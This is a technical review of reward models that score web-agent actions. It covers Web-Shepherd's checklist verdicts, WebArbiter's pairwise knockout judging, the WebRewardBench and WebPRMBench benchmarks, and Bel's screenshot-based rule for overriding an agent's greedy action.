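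### Training on critiques and verdicts

Each training example contains a checklist, a page and one proposed action with its thought. The target output is a critique followed by a verdict of "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" on each checklist item. In the MacBook task, the annotator typed the product's name into the search box, which received "Yes", "No" and "No", while a policy's click on an unrelated element received "No" on all three items.

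Web-Shepherd learns to write this text in the same way that language models learn to write any other text. If y is the critique and verdicts joined together, C the checklist, o the page and a the action, the training loss is

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), C, o, a)

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the target text a high probability. Because the verdicts come after the critique, the model can use the critique when it judges each item. Each example contains only one action, so the loss does not directly reward ranking a right action above a wrong one, and the ranking has to come from accurate verdicts.

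Kim and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Three passes over the data took only about 16 GPU-hours in total.

### Turning verdicts into a score

A plain verdict hides how sure the model is. Web-Shepherd therefore reads the probabilities behind each verdict. For a checklist with L items, one judgment gives the action the score

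r = (1/L) Σ_l [P(Yes for item l) + 0.5 × P(In Progress for item l)]

The scorer computes P(Yes) by combining the probabilities of several wordings of the same verdict, such as "yes", "Done" and "Completed", and it does the same for the other two labels. The model writes five separate judgments at temperature 1, and the final reward is the average of their scores.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest blue kettle in stock. The agent has searched for kettles and is looking at the results. One candidate is to apply the "Blue" filter. The other is to click "Add to Cart" beside the first kettle, which is red. In this invented example, the first judgment of each action gives these probabilities:

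| Subgoal | Filter: Yes | Filter: In Progress | Filter: score | Cart: Yes | Cart: In Progress | Cart: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the kettles | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Narrow the list to blue kettles in stock | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Identify the cheapest | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Add it to the cart | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
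| Average | | | **0.40** | | | **0.38** |

The filter scores slightly higher. Suppose the other four judgments give the filter 0.37, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.42, and give the cart click 0.39, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.32. With only the second judgment, the agent would have put the red kettle in the cart. Over all five judgments, the filter averages 0.40 and the cart click averages 0.35.

The two candidates get the same score for the first subgoal because the agent has already completed it. Web-Shepherd marks an item "Yes" if either the current action or an earlier one satisfies it, so completed items raise every candidate's score equally and don't affect the choice. Candidates often differ on only one item. With five items, moving one from "No" to "In Progress" adds only 0.1, and a little noise can cancel that out.

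The scale also cannot distinguish harmful actions from useless ones. Its lowest verdict, "No", applies both to a pointless scroll and to a click that pays for the wrong product. A harmful action can even get partial credit for resembling a late subgoal, as the cart click does here. To prevent harmful mistakes, a developer would need a separate check on actions such as paying or deleting.

The score measures progress roughly as intended. Kim and colleagues plotted it over 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, and found that it rose steadily in the successful attempts and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones.

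### WebRewardBench

Running a web agent on live sites is a slow way to test a reward model, so Kim and colleagues also built WebRewardBench, a set of recorded steps. Each step comes with one right action and four wrong ones, and the reward model has to rank the right one first. There are 707 steps from Mind2Web, which use its existing demonstrations, and 69 from WebArena, for which Kim and colleagues recorded their own. The benchmark reports three metrics:

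- Mean reciprocal rank averages 1/rank of the right action, so a step counts 1 if the right action comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Random ranking scores about 46%.
- Step accuracy is the share of steps where the right action comes first. Random ranking scores 20%.
- Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks where the right action comes first at every step. Random ranking succeeds less than 1% of the time on a task of three or more steps.

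Step accuracy here measures only selection accuracy, because a right action is always available and coverage is therefore 100%.

Web-Shepherd's 8B model has a mean reciprocal rank of 91.3%, a step accuracy of 86.1% and a trajectory accuracy of 63.7%, averaged over the benchmark's four parts (three from Mind2Web and one from WebArena). The 3B model scores 88.5%, 81.2% and 51.4% on the same metrics. According to Kim and colleagues' abstract, Web-Shepherd is about 30 points more accurate than a prompted GPT-4o.

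On the WebArena part, Web-Shepherd scored 85.0% and a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 5.0%. These must be trajectory accuracies, since no whole number of steps out of 69 gives 85.0%. They fit a set of 20 tasks, with Web-Shepherd getting 17 right and GPT-4o-mini getting one. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval for Web-Shepherd's accuracy runs from about 64% to 95%.

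The small WebArena part is also the fairest test of whether the model works on unfamiliar sites. Web-Shepherd's training data came from Mind2Web's pool of websites, and some of its checklists from Mind2Web's training instructions. Kim and colleagues treat only WebArena as outside the training distribution.

The benchmark's scores are probably higher than they would be in a live agent. The benchmark supplies a reference checklist for each task, so a model that uses it avoids errors from planning its own. The tasks are also short, averaging about three and a half steps. If the 8B model ranked steps correctly 86.1% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every step right on 59% of such tasks, close to the 63.7% observed. On ten-step tasks, it would do so only 22% of the time. A live agent can do better than that, because it sometimes recovers from a bad choice and many steps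 offer several good candidates or only one distinct candidate.

### How much the checklist helps

Kim and colleagues also tested a prompted judge, which rated each action from 1 to 5 when it had no checklist and chose among the same three verdicts as Web-Shepherd when it had one. In live browsing with GPT-4o-mini as both policy and judge, adding the checklist raised the success rate from 15.8% to 24.2%. The same policy reached 23.6% without any action selection. The prompted judge therefore barely changed the agent's success rate even with a checklist, and any real improvement over the unaided agent had to come from training the judge.

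Checklists work partly because they include an "In Progress" label. When Kim and colleagues gave models a reference checklist and allowed only "Yes" or "No", the rewards were less reliable than with all three labels. A likely reason is that most single actions do not finish a subgoal, so a judge with only two labels would have to answer "No" for both a useful first step and a useless one.

Kim and colleagues then measured checklist quality directly. GPT-4o compared each checklist with the reference and rated it from 1 to 5 on validity (no wrong or irrelevant items), granularity (a suitable level of detail) and coverage of the goal (no missing steps). Each figure is the average of three ratings.

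| Source of the checklist | Goal coverage | Granularity | Validity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 8B model that only writes checklists | 3.97 | 4.17 | 4.50 | 4.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 3.97 | 4.21 | 4.36 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 4.15 | 4.42 | 4.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.92 | 4.12 | 4.39 | 4.14 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 3.68 | 3.97 | 4.07 | 3.91 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 3.60 | 3.97 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
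| Early Web-Shepherd model | 2.74 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.97 |

Kim and colleagues trained the early model to write a checklist without analysing the task first, and they blame its low ratings on the missing analysis. The final Web-Shepherd models write checklists and judge actions, but their checklists are slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's. An 8B model trained only to write checklists writes better ones than any of these models. A developer can have the 8B model write the checklist and Web-Shepherd score the actions.

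Every source gets its lowest rating for goal coverage, so missing subgoals are a bigger weakness than invented ones. An action that serves a missing subgoal earns no credit for it. For example, if the checklist leaves out logging in, the click that opens the login page may score no better than a pointless one.

Kim and colleagues scored actions with checklists from the early model, the final models and the references, and found that better checklists led to more accurate rewards. The model still made mistakes with the reference checklists. Beyond a certain point, the model's ability to read the page and work out what an action would do limits its accuracy.

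More information about the page does not always help. Web-Shepherd can take a screenshot along with the accessibility tree, but Kim and colleagues suggest that combining text and images can add ambiguity and noise, which lowers accuracy.

### Probabilities and repeated judgments

Kim and colleagues compared four ways to get a score from the same trained model, pairing either the plain verdicts or the probabilities with either one judgment at temperature 0 or the average of five at temperature 1. All figures are averages over the four parts of WebRewardBench.

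| Scoring method | 3B: step accuracy | 3B: trajectory accuracy | 8B: step accuracy | 8B: trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdicts, one judgment | 60.7% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 14.8% |
| Probabilities, one judgment | 77.0% | 43.1% | 79.2% | 48.2% |
| Plain verdicts, five judgments | 75.2% | 29.5% | 82.9% | 51.6% |
| Probabilities, five judgments | 81.2% | 51.4% | 86.1% | 63.7% |

With a single judgment, reading the probabilities improves step accuracy by 16 points for the 3B model and 12 for the 8B model. This adds almost no computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

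Ties are a likely reason for the size of the gain. With plain verdicts, a four-item checklist allows only nine scores (0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1), and the items the agent has already completed are the same for every candidate. In the kettle example, the filter scores 0.375 with plain verdicts, and the cart click would have scored the same if the judge had marked its last item "In Progress". Averaging five plain judgments also breaks ties, which may be why it does nearly as well as the single probability reading for the 3B model and does better for the 8B model.

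Going from one judgment to five, with probabilities, adds 4 points of step accuracy for the 3B model and 7 for the 8B model. The trajectory gains are larger, at 8 and 16 points, because small gains in step accuracy compound. But five judgments require generating about five times as much text. An agent with limited compute could use one judgment on most steps and ask for four more only when the top two candidates score about the same.

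### Bradley–Terry training

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of written verdicts. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another. The reward model gives each action a single number r, and the formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(a⁺ beats a⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)]))

Here a⁺ is the right action and a⁻ is the rejected one. If a⁺ scores 1 point higher than a⁻, the formula gives it a 73% chance of beating a⁻. If it scores 1 point lower, the chance is 27%. The training loss is −log P(a⁺ beats a⁻), which is 0.31 in the first case and 1.31 in the second, so training raises the score of a⁺ relative to that of a⁻. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged.

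Kim and colleagues found that a 3B model trained on the same data with a Bradley–Terry objective did worse than the 3B Web-Shepherd, especially on the WebArena part. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model made poor use of the checklist and was less sensitive to progress on the task. The objective had seemed a natural fit for best-of-n selection, since both need only a ranking.

The experiment shows that the generative version works better as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss function. Web-Shepherd writes a critique before its verdicts, which gives it extra computation and lets it work through each subgoal. It also learns from every token of the critique, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns only which of two actions is better. Web-Shepherd's standard setting also averages five judgments. A Bradley–Terry model that wrote a critique before producing its score would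 be a closer comparison.

Bradley–Terry scoring still has the practical advantage of producing a score in one pass over the page, without generating text, whereas Web-Shepherd in its standard setting generates 25 critiques for a step with five candidates.

### More wrong examples per right one

Kim and colleagues also varied the share of rejected actions in the training data and tested the resulting reward models in live browsing on WebArena-Lite. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the success rate was 23.6% without a reward model, 24.9% with one trained on equal numbers of right and rejected actions, and 32.1% with one trained on four rejected actions for each right one. The gap between the two reward models is 12 tasks out of 165, which could be partly luck on single runs.

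The published table labels both models 8B, but the label is probably wrong. The second row's total and its scores on each of the five sites exactly match the 3B model's main results, while the 8B model scored 34.5% in the main results. The comparison is fair if both rows are from the 3B model, but if the first row is from an 8B model, the comparison mixes two sizes and understates the effect of the extra examples.

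A larger share of wrong examples could make a model answer "No" too often. This does little harm to selection, because lowering every candidate's score by a similar amount leaves their order unchanged. It would matter more for an agent that accepts or rejects a single action by comparing its score with a fixed threshold.

### What a judgment costs

Kim and colleagues put the cost of the 3B model at $4.67 per 1,000 instances, based on renting one A100 GPU at $1.19 an hour. An instance averages 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens. For the other models, they multiplied the same token counts by the providers' prices.

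| Judge | Published cost per 1,000 instances |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $435.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $273.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | $53.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $43.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $13.37 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | $4.67 |

The claim that Web-Shepherd is ten times cheaper than GPT-4o-mini depends on a GPT-4o-mini cost of $43.57, which looks like a mistake. At OpenAI's 2025 list price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, the same number of tokens would cost $13.37, making Web-Shepherd about three times cheaper. The GPT-4o figure reflects an older price. At the 2025 rate of $2.50 and $10, it would be about $223, or 48 times Web-Shepherd's cost instead of 93. The same calculation reproduces the published Claude figure to the cent.

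The output length suggests that an instance is one action judged five times, at about 390 tokens per judgment. If so, scoring five candidates at each of ten steps costs about 23 cents with the 3B model, compared with 67 cents for GPT-4o-mini and $11 for GPT-4o. Almost all of the tokens are input, because the model rereads a long page for every judgment. The five judgments of an action share the same input, and the five candidates at a step share most of it, so a server could cut the cost further by processing the shared text only once. The $4.67 figure applies only if the GPU is always busy. A developer with occasional traffic would also pay for idle hours, and could find the prompted model cheaper.

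## Scoring actions by written comparison

Web-Shepherd scores each candidate action separately, so the agent's choice can depend on a difference of a few hundredths between scores. WebArbiter (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) compares two candidates at a time. It writes down the criteria that matter for the task and page, evaluates both actions against them, and chooses the better one.

### What the model reads and writes

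The input contains the instruction, the page's accessibility tree, the starting and current addresses, the previous actions, and the two candidate actions, each with the policy's thought. The output consists of a summary of the page, a list of weighted criteria, a comparison of the two actions, and a verdict for one of them. In one GitLab comparison, WebArbiter gave 60% of the weight to how well an action fitted the task and 25% to whether it referred to the right element. These weights are only text, and no program adds them up, so the verdict need not follow from them.

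In one example pair, the user wants the 2026 submission page on ICLR's website, and the candidate actions are clicking "Call for Papers" and clicking "About". The thought behind each click sounds reasonable. A judge scoring the "About" click alone might give it partial credit for looking in a plausible place, but it is clearly the worse choice when compared with "Call for Papers".

### Training by imitation, then by reward

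Zhang and colleagues trained WebArbiter on Web-Shepherd's data, pairing each right action with a rejected one. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the model learns to imitate comparisons written by o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. The loss has the same form as Web-Shepherd's, with o3's comparison and the correct verdict as the target text. The released dataset for this stage has 9,642 examples.

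Imitation also copies the teacher's mistakes, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning on another 18,921 pairs. WebArbiter now writes its own comparison and gets a reward R of +1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model from the first stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the current model's output probabilities have moved from it. The penalty discourages large departures from the style of reasoning the model learned from o3. It is fairly weak, since β is 0.001 and the rewards for right and wrong verdicts differ by 2. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1, so apart from the penalty, maximizing the objective means maximizing accuracy.

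The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several comparisons of the same pair and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Zhang and colleagues sample seven. If five are right, the average reward is 0.43. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each right comparison a weight of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If all seven have the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

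The reward depends only on the verdict. A model that misreads the page in its comparison but still picks the right action earns +1. The written reasons therefore do not prove why the model chose an action, though they help a developer look for errors.

### Choosing one of five by knockout

A model that compares two actions at a time needs a procedure for choosing among five. Following *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), Zhang and colleagues use a knockout tournament, which pairs candidates at random and sends each winner to the next round. If a round has an odd number of candidates, one sits out and advances. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so choosing among five always takes four comparisons, whereas Web-Shepherd in its standard setting writes 25 critiques for the same step.

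*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) gives the rule for odd numbers, which is that the unpaired candidate advances. If WebArbiter's tournament works this way, a candidate may need one, two or three wins. Suppose there is one right action, and the judge picks it over any wrong action 80% of the time, independently in each match. With random pairing, the right action wins the tournament with probability

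(1/5 + 4/5 × 0.8) × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8) × 0.8 ≈ 58%

The figure is 80% if it sits out both early rounds and 51% if it plays all three matches. A developer could let the action that the policy proposed most often sit out, which would combine the vote with the judge's verdicts without adding any comparisons.

Separate comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it compares B and C first, B wins but then loses to A. Whichever candidate is left out of the first comparison wins in the same way. Scores like Web-Shepherd's cannot produce such a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order.

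The theory of knockout selection relies on assumptions that rule out most of this problem. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes a knockout algorithm that finds a nearly best option with high probability. Its guarantee requires, among other things, that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether WebArbiter's verdicts meet this condition. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that early elimination of strong candidates is rarely a problem in practice, but its candidates are complete solutions to tasks such as mathematics questions.

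A round robin compares every pair and so reveals cycles, but it needs ten comparisons for five candidates. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes several ways to turn the results into a ranking. The simplest, Copeland's method, counts each candidate's wins and losses. Another fits a Bradley–Terry score to each candidate.

The order of the two actions in the prompt may also affect the verdict. WebArbiter's prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order, and the right action can appear in either position in its test data, so a preference for one position would lower its measured accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changes when the two actions swap places. Running each match in both orders would take eight calls instead of four. Accuracy rose with the number of verdicts sampled in their tests, but while repeated sampling helps with random errors, it cannot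 remove a consistent preference for one position.

### WebPRMBench

To test their model on more kinds of website, Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench, a set of 1,150 steps, each with one right action and four wrong ones. Mind2Web supplies 707 of the steps, WebArena 201, WorkArena (office tasks on the ServiceNow platform) 212, and AssistantBench (research tasks on the open web) 30. Outside Mind2Web, the right actions come from successful attempts by AI agents, which annotators cut to the shortest working path. The wrong actions come from various models, and the team used rules and manual review to remove any that might work.

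Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons between the right action and one wrong action where the judge picks the right action. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of steps where the right action beats all four wrong ones. If the judge is correct in 80% of comparisons and its errors are independent, best-of-n accuracy is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The knockout's 58% is higher because the right action has to beat only the opponents it meets.

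The judge's errors are not independent, so the same pairwise accuracy can produce very different best-of-n accuracies. At 80% pairwise accuracy, the judge gets an average of 0.8 of the four comparisons per step wrong. Best-of-n accuracy is 80% if it gets all four wrong on a fifth of the steps and none wrong on the rest, but only 20% if it gets exactly one wrong on four fifths of the steps. In the results below, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini have almost the same pairwise accuracy, but GPT-5's best-of-n accuracy is almost nine points higher because its errors fall on fewer steps.

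| Judge | Pairwise, average | Best-of-n, average | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 56.9% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 60.3% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.1% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 66.4% | 43.3% | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| WebArbiter 3B | 83.7% | 59.1% | 78.4% | 56.2% | 46.7% | 54.8% |
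| WebArbiter 7B | 89.2% | 74.6% | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| WebArbiter 8B | 91.1% | 76.7% | 94.1% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 65.4% |

The last four columns show best-of-n accuracy. The 8B WebArbiter uses a newer base model, Qwen3. Web-Shepherd's pairwise figure is the average of its four published component scores, because the published average of 64.3% does not match them.

WebArbiter 7B leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points overall, but most of that lead comes from Mind2Web, the source of the websites in WebArbiter's training data. On the other three environments combined, WebArbiter ranked the right action first on 69.5% of steps, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5. That is still a good result for a model small enough to run on a single GPU. WebArbiter also beat Web-Shepherd in live browsing.

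The benchmark also gives some evidence that comparing actions works better than rating them. Its Mind2Web part is the same size as WebRewardBench's, and the percentages in the Web-Shepherd paper fit the same split into three subsets, so the two benchmarks probably share these steps. When GPT-4o-mini rated each action from 1 to 5, it ranked the right action first on 13% of steps. That is worse than random ranking, probably because tied ratings counted as errors. It reached 41% when it rated with a reference checklist and 51% when it compared pairs without one. GPT-4o scored 31%, 50% and 53% with the same three methods. If the wrong actions are also the same in both benchmarks, prompted judges do at least as well by comparing actions as by rating them with a good checklist.

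### What each part of the training adds

Zhang and colleagues trained several variants of the 7B model to separate the effects of imitation, written criteria and reinforcement learning. The figures are best-of-n accuracies.

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% | 42.8% |
| Right answers only, no reasoning | 60.9% | 52.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
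| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with criteria | 88.0% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| Imitation without criteria, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 55.2% |
| Imitation with criteria (10,000 pairs) | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Full WebArbiter | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled accuracy on Mind2Web but left the model worse than its untrained version on WebArena. The model had evidently learned something specific to the training data. Writing reasons was not enough to prevent this. The variant that imitated o3's reasoning without explicit criteria had the best Mind2Web score but still did poorly in the other environments. Adding the criteria lowered the Mind2Web score by about 5 points and raised the score in each of the other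 environments by at least 25.

After imitation with criteria, reinforcement learning added 26 points on Mind2Web, 15 on WorkArena and 7 on WebArena. Continuing with answer-only training instead lowered the average from 60.3% to 58.5%, even though it used more data. The AssistantBench figures deserve little weight because they cover only 30 steps, so each step changes the score by 3.3 points, and some published percentages, such as 33.6%, do not correspond to a whole number of steps.

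### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Web-Shepherd 8B ranked the right action first on 95.7% (66 of 69) of the WebArena steps in WebRewardBench, but on 43.9% of the WebArena steps in WebPRMBench. Step accuracy and best-of-n accuracy measure the same thing when there are no ties, and the gap between the two results is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the 52-point drop probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues ran Web-Shepherd, which they do not describe. They report 73.7% on the Mind2Web steps that the benchmarks appear to share. The results published by Web-Shepherd's developers work out to 84% with reference checklists and 77% with checklists Web-Shepherd wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues' lower figure could reflect fewer judgments per action, or plain verdicts in place of probabilities, which would produce more ties. But this difference of 4 to 10 points does not explain the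 full drop. The checklists do not explain it either, since Web-Shepherd scored 94.2% on the 69 WebArena steps with its own.

The mix of websites may also matter, since 65 of WebPRMBench's 201 WebArena steps are on the map site, where a good action often depends on the exact wording of a search. But even if Web-Shepherd had failed every map step and kept its 95.7% on the others, it would have scored 65%.

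The wrong actions also come from different sets of models. Those in WebRewardBench came from GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models, which also supplied many of the wrong actions in Web-Shepherd's training data. WebPRMBench adds wrong actions from stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. But these steps were not especially hard for prompted judges. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher on WebPRMBench's WebArena part than on its Mind2Web part, while Web-Shepherd scored 30 points lower.

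The thoughts attached to the right actions could explain that pattern. In Web-Shepherd's training data, a language model wrote these thoughts after seeing what each action led to. Web-Shepherd's developers also had language models add thoughts to the right actions in WebRewardBench after those actions had been collected. In WebPRMBench's environments other than Mind2Web, the right actions come from agents that mostly wrote their thoughts before acting. A model that had learned to recognise thoughts written afterwards would do well on WebRewardBench and Mind2Web and badly elsewhere, as Web-Shepherd did. The WebArbiter variants trained without imitation or without criteria show the same pattern. Having one model rewrite all the thoughts without seeing any outcomes, and then scoring the actions again, would test this explanation directly.

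Neither paper runs Web-Shepherd on both sets of WebArena steps under the same protocol, so the causes have not been separated. Zhang and colleagues show that WebArbiter did better than Web-Shepherd under their own protocol, but not how far Web-Shepherd falls short when run as its developers intended. Web-Shepherd raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by about 11 points in live tests on WebArena-Lite, which suggests that it is considerably more useful on these sites than its near-random 25.5% on WorkArena would imply.

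### Two GitLab cases against checklists

Zhang and colleagues give two examples where Web-Shepherd chose the wrong action and WebArbiter the right one. In the first, the agent was on a GitLab project's home page and had to create a milestone. One candidate action opened "Issues", which leads directly to milestones, and the other opened "Project information". Web-Shepherd chose "Project information", a typical early step in such tasks but an unnecessary detour here. WebArbiter identified the direct route on the page and chose "Issues".

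The other task was to find the merge request (a proposed code change) behind a broken link, check whether anyone had replied, and respond. The page listed several merge requests without showing which one the link referred to. Web-Shepherd favoured opening one of them, while WebArbiter favoured searching for the right one first. The checklist made it easy to mistakenly favour opening one, because opening any merge request looks like progress on a subgoal such as "open the merge request".

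A more specific checklist could have prevented this second error by requiring the agent to identify the merge request before opening it. The milestone error is harder to prevent in advance, because the best route depends on what the page shows. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples to illustrate how checklists fail, so the examples provide little evidence of how often that happens.

### Turning several ratings into one number

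A reward model can also score an action without writing anything. Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, trained a model called Similar that predicts five separate ratings and combines them into one number. To get training labels, they ran an agent onward several times from each step and recorded how the attempts ended. Three of the ratings come from these runs:

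- Helpfulness is the step's share of the progress needed to finish. In a three-step task where every step is right, each gets 1/3, and a step from which no run succeeds gets a negative value.
- Odds of success is the fraction of runs from this step that complete the task.
- Efficiency is the reduction in the average number of steps remaining, divided by the number remaining at the start.

GPT-4o supplied the other two as yes-or-no labels for whether the step is relevant to the task and whether it follows sensibly from the previous one.

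The published formula for helpfulness has its sign reversed. It multiplies by 1 − 2r, where r is 1 if any run succeeds, so useful steps would get negative values, contrary to the worked example.

Similar reads the instruction, the screenshot and the action, and a linear layer turns its internal representation h into five predictions s = Wᵀh. Training minimises the squared difference between these and the labels. A small second network then reads the prompt and produces five weights w_k that are positive and add up to 1. The final reward is

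R = Σ_k w_k s_k

Miao and colleagues train the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Efficiency can therefore count for more on one task than on another.

Similar chose the better of two actions 60.8% of the time on its own test, compared with 39.5% for GPT-4o. Guessing would give 50%, so Similar's result is less impressive than the gap suggests. GPT-4o probably scored below 50% because tied scores counted as errors.

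Their ablation tested the rewards as a guide for tree search on WebArena tasks held out from training. The agent succeeded on 20.6% of tasks without a reward model, 22.5% with only GPT-4o's relevance and coherence ratings, 35.9% with only the three ratings from simulated runs, and 38.2% with all five. Adding GPT-4o's two ratings to the other three thus gained only about six tasks out of roughly 240. The three ratings based on actual outcomes accounted for most of the improvement, but collecting them requires a site that researchers can reset many times.

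Zhang and colleagues criticise such models for reducing progress to an opaque number. The criticism is fair with respect to explanations, since Similar gives no reasons that a policy could use to revise an action. Zhang and colleagues did not test Similar on WebPRMBench, so it is unknown whether it also ranks web actions less accurately.

### Newer reward models

In September 2026, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* came close to WebArbiter's accuracy with a judge that writes no reasoning. A separate world model, which predicts the result of an action, first describes the page each candidate action would produce. The judge then reads two candidates with these descriptions and picks the better one.

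The world model is trained to write a description of the next page that lets a second language model tell the true next page from one that a different action produced. It is rewarded when the second model chooses correctly. The usual approach is to train a world model to reproduce the next page's text, but most of that text is the same whichever action the agent takes. The training and test data contain 30,920 pairs of true and alternative next pages from WebArena's sites. On held-out pairs, the second model used the descriptions to pick the right page 80.8% of the time. The figure was 47.8%, no better than guessing, for a world model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole accessibility tree.

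With a 7B judge, average best-of-n accuracy on WebPRMBench was 55.8% without predictions, 67.6% with predictions from an existing world model, and 72.7% with predictions from the new one. WebArbiter 7B scored 74.6%. The 55.8% is Zhang and colleagues' published figure for answer-only training, so some of the gain from 55.8% to 67.6% may come from differences in how the two groups trained their judges. The new world model's advantage over the existing one came mostly from Mind2Web, where it added 16 points, while it added 4 on WebArena and lost 2 on WorkArena. Even so, a judge given predictions of an action's consequences seems to need much less written reasoning.

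*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) divides a completed attempt into subgoals, then scores each action both on its own and as part of its group. These rewards can train a better policy, but because they are available only after the attempt, they can't be used to choose between actions before execution.

*Beveridge* (November 2026) describes a fast decision model that picks the next browser step itself, taking about 0.2 seconds on a hotel page. Training on web tasks raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 98.2% on 500 generated pages from types of site it had not seen. The evidence from real websites is limited to 24 recorded steps and two live tasks.

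## Judging actions on the screenshot, and when to overrule the agent

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter judge a click mainly by reading the page as text, which works when the policy picks a numbered element from the accessibility tree. Many agents instead work from a screenshot and click at coordinates. A judge cannot tell from the text "click at (412, 1088)" whether the click would hit a "Post" button or blank space.

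### What a text-only judge misses

*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much its judge depends on the screenshot. On a test set of single steps in graphical user interfaces (GUIs), the judge classified actions as right or wrong with 73.5% accuracy with the screenshot and 57.6% without it. A rule based only on the type of action, such as click or scroll, scored 63.6%.

A screenshot taken before a click may not show whether the element will respond. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) compared critics that check an action after the browser or phone has executed it. On actions that had no effect, a critic using text descriptions of the expected change had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 62.7%, while one comparing the screens before and after scored 84.2%. On purely visual changes, such as an icon switching on, the scores were 58.3% and 84.3%. The gap is probably smaller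 for agents that use an accessibility tree, which often marks disabled buttons.

### Drawing each candidate where it acts

At each step, Bel takes the policy's greedy action and eight actions sampled at temperature 1.0. It merges actions of the same type if their text or direction matches and their points fall in the same cell of a 100 × 100 grid. This leaves an average of 4.7 distinct candidates per step. For each candidate click, Bel makes a separate copy of the screenshot and draws a translucent red circle where the click would land. Actions without a position, such as scrolling or stopping, come with an unmarked screenshot and a text description.

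Bel sends each copy, along with the instruction and the action history, to Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe. Jev takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The question is whether the agent's decision is correct, and Bel uses the probability of "correct" as the candidate's score. Since Jev scores every candidate separately on the same scale, Bel can compare a click with a scroll or a decision to stop.

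Scoring 1,000 steps this way costs $0.83, compared with $34.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a prompted judge. The $0.83 doesn't include the cost of sampling the nine proposals.

### The override rule

Let p_0 be the score of the greedy action a_0, and let p_best be the highest score, which belongs to candidate a_best. Bel executes

- a_best, if p_0 < τ and p_best − p_0 ≥ m
- a_0, otherwise

The threshold τ protects greedy actions that already score well, and the margin m is the lead that a rival needs.

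In one live test, the agent had to tick several words and press "Submit", but its greedy action was to press "Submit" with one word still unticked. Suppose Jev scores that action 0.15 and scores ticking the missing word 0.90 (the numbers are invented). With τ = 0.8 and m = 0, the agent ticks the word, as it did in the real test. If "Submit" had scored 0.84, above τ, the agent would have pressed it even though ticking the word scored higher. With m = 0.2, the agent would also keep a greedy action scoring 0.50 over an alternative scoring 0.65.

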